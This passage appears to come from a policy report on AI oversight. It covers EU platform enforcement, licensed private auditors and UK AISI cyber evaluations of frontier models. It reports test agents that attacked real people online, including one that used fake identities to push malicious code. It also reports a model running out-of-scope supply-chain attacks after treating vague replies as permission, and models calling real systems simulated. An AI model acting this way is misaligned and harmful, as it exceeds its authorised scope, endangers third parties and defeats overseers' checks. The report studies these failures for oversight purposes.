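Political pressure is harder to measure. When the Commission fined X, it issued a press release on a Friday afternoon, and none of its leaders defended the decision in public. Alaphilippe reads this as reluctance to claim a victory. *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), from the European digital rights group EDRi, instead praises the Commission for acting "despite political pressure". These readings can both be right. Pressure clearly affected how the Commission presented the fine, but nobody has shown whether it delayed the decision, or by how long. In the Google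 case, the influence came largely from competitors, whose complaints helped end the 2014 settlement.

It is hard to tell from a published decision whether a regulator was short of staff. The Commission took 31 months to issue preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements, which could have been because the team had too many cases or because it was working carefully on a difficult one.

This record doesn't show that regulators understand technology well enough, because it contains only cases that a regulator understood well enough to bring. If Google had changed its rankings in a way that nobody outside the company noticed, there would have been no case. Regulators also had a lot of help. Rival companies explained to the Commission how Google's results harmed them, and civil society groups collected evidence against X. They didn't need permission from Google or X to do this, because anyone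 could look at a search page or buy a checkmark.

### Whether slow cases still work

A slow fine can still deter. Google's fine was the largest the Commission had imposed on a single company up to then. It comes to about €355 million for each year of the conduct, counting only from the opening of the case to the end of the 90 days. Google came out ahead only if favouring its own service earned it more than that per year. Regulators can partly correct for delay by raising the fine for a longer breach, and Bellissens notes that the Commission took duration into account when it fined X.

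A company also weighs how likely a fine is to survive in court. The formula for an expected penalty given earlier can include this, along with the fact that money paid later costs a company less today:

value of the threat today = chance the fine survives × fine ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

Suppose a regulator could fine a company €900 million either after two years, with a 40% chance that the fine survives in court, or after six years, with an 80% chance. At an interest rate of 8%, the expected fine has a present value of about €309 million in the first case and €454 million in the second. The later fine is therefore the greater threat, even though the company can continue the conduct for four more years.

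Courts throw out weak cases. After a court dismissed its complaint against Meta in 2021, the FTC had to rewrite it, and each year of delay helped Meta. Even a long investigation can fail. Eight days after the final judgment on Google Shopping, another EU court annulled a separate €1.49 billion fine on Google because the Commission had not properly examined some of Google's advertising contracts. The first court to review the Google Shopping decision had also overturned part of it, the finding that Google had abused its position in general search.

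Deterrence does little for people harmed while a case is under way. A price comparison service that went bankrupt in 2013 gained nothing from a fine in 2017. In the TikTok Lite case, the Commission protected users within two days by threatening to suspend the rewards, and still had time to examine the evidence. To order such a suspension, a regulator has to show that serious harm is likely before the investigation ends, which it can do only if it learns of the conduct early.

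## Private auditors licensed by the state, and who pays them

In several of the platform cases, regulators learned of a problem from rivals or users after the product had reached millions of people. An auditor with regular access to the company's records might have found it sooner. The proposal for licensed private auditors is based on the premise that legislatures and agencies will stay behind AI companies. It would require each developer to hire an auditor. California and Illinois passed laws on private AI auditors in 2026, but neither state adopted the whole proposal.

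### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first published their version in December 2019. In their version, a legislature first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's software may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. To get a licence, private regulators have to show that their methods achieve the outcome. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, but several compete for their business. The government keeps auditing the regulators.

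A private regulator could write rules, monitor companies and penalise violations, much as an agency does. Hadfield and Clark also expect it to invent tools that they doubt the public sector would build. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems performed. One private regulator could also hold licences in many countries, and a government could accept tests that a regulator had carried out elsewhere.

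In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman apply the idea to independent verification organisations. The government defines outcomes on matters such as biological risk or child safety, and several organisations compete to verify each one. The verifier designs and runs the tests, and the government can revoke its licence if the technology has made its methods obsolete. The scheme deals with regulatory lag by letting verifiers change their tests without a new law, and those that fail to do so risk losing their business. Hadfield and Freedman's main precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit organisation that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under government supervision. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes this kind of legislation.

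Licensing by outcome works best when the harm is common enough to count. Fraud happens every day, so a government would soon notice if one private bank regulator's clients had more of it. Disasters caused by frontier AI should be rare. Suppose the clients of a careful verifier have a 0.5% chance of causing one each year, and those of a careless verifier a 2% chance. After five years, the careful verifier would have a 97.5% chance of a clean record and the careless one a 90% chance, so the government would have to judge their methods instead. That takes technical expertise, which the government was supposed to need less of under this scheme.

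### The voluntary version

The policy researcher Dean Ball calls his version of state-licensed auditing "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom turned his proposal into model legislation. Ball has since joined OpenAI (Singer, Bateman et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

California's SB 813 was the first bill to take up private governance of AI. Under its 2025 draft, a developer could choose to follow the standards of a private body licensed by the state's Attorney General. In return, the bill would have protected the developer from tort lawsuits by people its systems had harmed. Anton Leicht criticised this bargain in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. He argued that companies would volunteer only if they feared the courts, which would give legislators a reason to leave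 liability law unpredictable. He added that a developer that expects its next model to transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit several years later. He also warned that governments would lose touch with the technology if private bodies did all the work.

His first two criticisms apply less to a compulsory scheme, where a developer must hire a verifier whether or not it fears being sued. The third applies to both voluntary and compulsory schemes.

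Later proposals offer developers less protection. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Connecticut enacted a pilot in the spring of 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original idea. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials.

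### How much an audit can establish

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
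| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine its systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For the developer that promised to run a simulated cyberattack before each release, an auditor at the first level might repeat the test on the model the company supplies and read the logs it hands over. At the second level, the auditor might also interview the engineers and compare the logs with internal records. The auditor could rule out that the company had prepared a less dangerous model for the audit only at the fourth level.

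Audits at the first two levels depend on how hard the auditor presses for evidence. An auditor who prefers not to press can accept the company's explanation, and readers of the report would find it hard to tell that this had happened.

### The laws in California and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but the enacted version is much weaker than the 2025 draft. It gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one. The law also drops the draft's liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The statute sets criteria for the verifiers but no safety outcomes for them to verify. Setting those outcomes was the government's main job in Hadfield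 and Clark's plan.

California's second law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may do this work. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by supplying details such as its certifications, working methods and services. The state does not test an auditor's competence in advance, though it can remove one that breaks the rules. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matters under audit.

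Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply to the company as soon as their work on it ends.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must hand over all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted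 versions of documents it publishes with redactions, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

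| | SB 813, California | AB 1405, California | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who may audit? | Bodies that the state designates, for audits under that title | Registered auditors, from 2029 | An independent third party with relevant expertise |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer can do both; pay may not depend on the result | The company can do both; the law does not treat reasonable pay as a conflict | The developer |
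| What does the state see? | The verifier's methods and changes in its funding | Registration details, and other information if it investigates a complaint | A redacted report |

A developer that skips the Illinois audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, $1 million is about 18 minutes of sales. The penalty may still deter developers from skipping the audit, because everyone would notice a missing report, but it does nothing to prevent a lenient one.

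### Why the client's money matters

AI Frontiers objects that a developer who selects and pays its own verifier gives that verifier a financial reason to be lenient. SB 813's ban on payment by result covers only the most obvious form of this incentive. The developer can still pay this year's fee in full, whatever the report finds, and hire somebody else next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has to consider how the developer will react to the report.

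Competition can weaken audits if developers mostly want a certificate, because the verifiers who ask the fewest questions will win the most business. Leicht compares these verifiers to the credit rating agencies, which gave good ratings to highly risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. In Hadfield and Clark's plan, by contrast, competition leads private regulators to develop better methods.

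Even when the company being audited pays the auditor, the auditor has some reason to be strict, because it would lose other clients and perhaps its licence if that company caused a disaster after a clean report. But if disasters are rare, that threat is distant, while the next contract is only a year away.

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer loses its own money if the developer causes harm, so it has a reason to inspect the developer properly. Hadfield and Freedman reply that insurers cannot price AI risks until governments have clear rules on liability. Insurers also have little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt them from one ten times worse, because they can lose no more than their capital. Insurance is better suited to moderate, fairly frequent harms, for which insurers can collect data on claims.

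### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of the objection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

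The researchers left about half of the factories under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of these factories. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which strongly suggests that the auditors falsified them.

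Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. They had good reason to do so because the regulator could close them down and was now receiving more accurate readings.

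The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked, all at once, so it supports the combination but can't show how much each change contributed. Leniency is also harder to prove in an AI audit than in a pollution audit. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's, but two competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety policy is adequate.

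### Facebook's privacy assessor

In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order required an outside assessor to examine the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. In December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data collected from Facebook users without their knowledge. A researcher had obtained the data through a personality quiz that gathered information about both the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

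Most of the collection happened before the period PwC assessed, so PwC could not have prevented it. But Facebook learned in December 2015 that another company had its users' data, and a good assessor would have wanted to know how Facebook checked what outside apps did with such data. The public version of the report is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot tell what PwC knew.

PwC may have been less inquisitive because Facebook was paying it, but its task as assessor was also narrow. Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that these assessments could rest largely on the company's own statements about its controls. An assessor can confirm that a company follows its written procedure without checking whether the procedure protects anyone.

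The FTC seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. When it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, its new order required the assessor to gather facts and run tests independently, and not to rely primarily on what Facebook's managers said. Facebook still pays for the assessments. Illinois has a comparable weakness. Each developer writes its own safety framework and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it, so a developer that promises little can pass easily.

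### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU built more protection into the yearly audits that Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. The platforms choose and pay the auditors, but the fee must not depend on the result. An auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

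The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a smaller company that specialises in testing algorithms.

The auditors gave negative conclusions on some duties and recommended changes. A platform must adopt these changes or explain in writing why it will not. Auditors can therefore find fault with clients who pay them, at least on duties specific enough to check, such as including the required features in a complaints system.

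The audits were less informative about the duties that matter most to the public. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children but does not define how much harm is acceptable. Critics complained that auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, even though compliance with those duties was most in doubt. In the cases against X and AliExpress described in the previous section, officials still had to do the detailed checking themselves.

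Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned of another problem in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the Act was final. Auditors may come to depend on very large platforms, because there are only a few and each is a valuable client. Auditors of frontier AI would have even fewer potential clients. If six developers had to hire an auditor every year, an audit firm that lost one would lose a sixth of its potential clients.

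No one has compared these auditors with a group selected and paid by the Commission, the kind of comparison Duflo and colleagues made in Gujarat, so the European record cannot show how much leniency remains. It does suggest that independence rules are of limited use when auditors have no firm standard to apply.

### Rewarding auditors for watching

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways a government could pay auditors. It could pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches, or it could pay every auditor in advance and take the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

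In the model, an auditor chooses to be careful or careless. A careful auditor buys better tools and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, but is one unit of money worse off than a careless auditor, who catches nobody. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide whether to work safely, but the government can't tell the difference. It offers a payment of 1.2 units. The table shows each kind of auditor's average earnings after costs.

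| How companies behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Money back: careful | Money back: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matters most because a careful auditor deters companies from cutting corners, which leaves no violations to find and no bounty to collect. With no income to cover the cost of good tools, auditors become careless, and companies go back to cutting corners. Under the second scheme, a careful auditor keeps the 1.2 units and is 0.2 ahead after costs, while a careless one has to return the money.

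The other rows show where the second scheme fails. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, even a careful auditor misses too many of them and loses money. If companies are always safe, a careless auditor keeps the full payment for doing nothing useful, and auditors grow complacent. Bova simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their most successful peers. Auditors stayed careless under bounties, but many became careful under the second scheme in cases where society wants safety and competition pushes companies to skip it.

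The benefit was smaller when the simulation had about ten AI companies instead of 50. Ten is closer to the number of frontier developers, so the result with 50 may be somewhat optimistic for this industry. Companies may also find it harder to judge an auditor's quality in practice than in the model.

The model also assumes that the government discovers every breach the auditor missed. Bova warns that the scheme depends on governments keeping a strong capacity to monitor the market. A small extension of the model shows how much this matters. If the government discovers only some of the missed breaches, a careless auditor sometimes keeps the money, and the payment has to be larger to make care worthwhile:

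minimum payment = extra cost of a careful audit ÷ chance that the government discovers a missed breach

Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million more than a careless one. If the government discovers every missed breach, the auditor must stand to lose just over $1 million. That sum rises to $2 million if the government discovers half of them, and to $10 million if it discovers one in ten. A government with no testers of its own would never have grounds to ask for its money back.

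### Which safeguards the evidence supports

Gujarat provides good evidence for having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor, when this is combined with repeat checks. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge the large developers proportionate fees to cover the cost of administering the law. The legislature could extend those fees to pay for the audits and let the agency assign the auditors. Developers would still bear the cost but could no longer reward a favorable report with another contract.

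Random assignment is harder with few qualified auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the law left about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before audits begin. If only three firms can do the work and one has recently advised the developer, the agency has two to choose from. It could still prevent the developer from making that choice and, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, combine specialists from several organisations.

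The agency does not need to recheck every audit. If six developers are each audited once a year and the agency rechecks two of those audits at random, a false report has a one-in-three chance of being rechecked. In the example above, the auditor would need to have just over $3 million at stake, assuming that a recheck always finds the fault. The possible loss of a licence counts towards that sum, because an auditor who loses it also loses several years of fees. The agency could use its own testers or outside contractors for the rechecks, provided the contractors do not depend on the same developers for work.

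The Facebook case supports requiring auditors to collect their own evidence instead of relying on the company's account. It also gives some support for sending the full report to the regulator, because a second reader can ask why the auditor never examined an obvious risk. Illinois could require this without publishing trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the unredacted report in some cases. They would also create a body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, to inspect AI auditors and revoke their accreditation.

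Legislators have found registration, waiting periods and bans on payment by result the easiest safeguards to pass, but there is much less evidence for them. They are cheap and remove some obvious conflicts of interest. But the European audits are subject to the last two and still left important duties poorly examined, and nobody has tested whether any of the three makes auditors more truthful while the client still chooses and pays them. Even a small registry costs money. In 2025 a California state agency estimated that an earlier draft of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The same money could pay 33 to 66 specialists $150,000 each to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

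Repeat checks will work best on the parts of an audit whose results others can reproduce. An agency can rerun a simulated cyberattack and compare the results, but it would find it harder to show that an auditor was too generous about a company's safety culture. To encourage truthful audits, the law should therefore require developers to make specific promises, such as a success rate above which they will not release a model. A second auditor could then prove the error if the first passed a company that should have failed.

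## What government testers have found, and what they missed

A public agency can catch a lenient auditor by repeating the auditor's tests, but only if its own staff know how to run them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and in 2026 it published enough results for outsiders to judge how well it tests. The American centre now called CAISSI stopped publishing its assessments in June.

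### The simulated company network

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to gaining full control, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

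Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But a single complete attack shows that the model can carry one out, which nobody had shown before.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, because the test network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI was also cautious about the model's failure to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the test didn't show how it would handle the industrial part.

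A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes in twenty attempts about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before. A government that tests one checkpoint before release may therefore know less than it thinks about the version the company is using a month later.

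OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. AISI's May post reports that it finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an earlier evaluation in which it finished in 2 of 10.

### Tests that models outgrow

By May, AISI was running out of difficult tasks. Only six of its shorter exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited its tokens to keep the results comparable with those of older models. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

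AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, "Zero Energy", which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had got through in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true rate of at least 74%, so this result is much firmer than April's.

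At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of task that models could handle would have roughly doubled while the team was building the network. Running the test was quicker and cheaper than building the network. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, so a dozen runs would cost about $2,000 and could finish within a day or two if they ran in parallel. A short testing period before release is not much of an obstacle once a test exists, but there is a shortage of people who can design the next one.

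The result is a little weaker than it looks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol should still be meaningful if Sol started with the same access. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the test also gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

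### The agents that attacked real people

AISI's worst mistake came between 25 and 28 July, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

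Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, to match the conditions a human attacker would work under, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the task also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped everything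 within about an hour.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents started attacking real targets under these conditions. His reaction is reasonable, especially since AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It knew how to contain the agents but had not reconsidered, as models improved, whether this test needed those controls too. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both let agents out of their own tests that summer, so the failure is weak evidence that public bodies are less competent than private ones.

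AISI published its errors and said it would ask METR to review the incident, though it declined interviews with Scientific American. It also promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks. It seems to have kept at least part of that promise, since it did the Zero Energy runs with the internet off. But the setup error in that test suggests it still needs to check its work more thoroughly.

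### GPT-6 Astra before its release

The July incident raised the question of whether a model would attack somebody it had been told to leave alone. AISI's April and May tests had not covered this, because they measured whether a model could carry out an attack when told to.

AISI examined this in GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, using a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. It counted how often a model carried out a complete supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people then install. The targets were outside the scope of the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

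| Model | Runs with a complete unsanctioned attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

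By contrast, at the launch on 3 September, OpenAI called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's simulation used its staff's everyday work, while AISI gave the models a difficult hacking exercise. A more capable model could also complete more attacks without being more inclined to attack. But AISI found that Astra also took part in unsanctioned attack activities more often overall, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

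A model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation. Transformer reports that Astra often considered this possibility, which might mean it would behave better outside one. In the same article, AISI replies that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

AISI says that information from past incidents helps it find failures of this kind, but that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem. The July incident shows how its testers can miss a new danger, though they did well at measuring dangers that someone had already encountered.

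### What happened to the releases

In July 2025, the American centre then called CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says the collaboration led it to resolve such vulnerabilities.

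| Test | When testers had the model | Conditions | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 (CAISI) | Early access, then tests of the released product | Testers probed the product's security | OpenAI fixed flaws |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 (AISI) | Before release | Network access, up to 100 million tokens an attempt | Anthropic kept it from the general public |
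| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (AISI) | Four days of runs | Classifiers off, internet open | AISI reported changes only to its own testing |
| GPT-6 Astra, reported September 2026 (AISI) | Before release | Classifiers off, simulation | OpenAI released it with classifiers and extra monitoring |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, reported December 2026 (AISI) | Before release | Safeguards off, internet off | OpenAI released it with stricter safeguards |

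AISI doesn't say in its posts on Mythos Preview how many days it had the model before release. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld the model because it was so good at finding security weaknesses, but AISI does not claim that its tests led to that decision. OpenAI had put its model on the market two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy result. It replied that AISI had tested an earlier version than the one on sale and that broader access to the model's cyber skills requires an extra security check, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. AISI's tests may have contributed to these safeguards, or OpenAI may have planned them anyway.

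Safeguards against misuse have also improved. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

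Developers have good reason to fix a specific flaw, because the repair takes little work and an attack on their customers would embarrass them. It is much harder for them to act on a finding that a model is too capable or too likely to break rules. They may have to delay the release or limit who can use the model, and the tester cannot make them do either.

### The American centre stops publishing

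The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research. PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026) and La Nación (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) carried the article, by Garance Burke. According to the article, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, which makes it look as if the halt happened that month.

The centre's pause in issuing assessments began in June. The Wall Street Journal reported it the week after President Trump signed his executive order on testing, in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which also appears in Hindustan Times. Unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop issuing assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre continued to test models internally. The White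 House had also told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The sources disagreed about the motive. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over evaluation and had given a new group work that the centre already did. Security agencies have a fair reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help an attacker. But AISI published scores and limitations without those details, so protecting them doesn't require withholding all results. The reason given for the halt no longer applied once agencies finished the voluntary testing framework in early August, yet the centre still wasn't publishing in November. Scale AI, not the centre, published the DualChem chemistry benchmark that autumn.

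The centre also lost two directors in four months. In April the White House asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, said in May that independent and rigorous measurement was essential for understanding frontier AI. He resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

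Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear officials could now alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. La Nación gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to spot one without published assessments.

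The ChatGPT Agent work shows that the centre had capable testers, but their skill did not protect their right to publish. No developer objected to their reports, and OpenAI even asked officials to preserve the centre and give it more to do.

### A request to test in America first

AISI depends on American companies, so the US government can also cut off its access. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The report, summarised in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, relied on a senior official and another unnamed source. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

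The official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The reason makes sense for a model that can find weaknesses in government networks. But if American agencies used the full 30 days that June's order allows and the developer released the model on day 31, AISI would get no time with it before release.

AISI had already missed one model, Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not give it access. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

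On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would have access to the most powerful models before release. AISI's tests of a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the new arrangement works. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

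Britain regained access to the models by lobbying. It could not have gone to court, because it had no legal right to them. A British law requiring access would have given AISI a stronger position with the companies, but the companies might then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

### The Medicare portal

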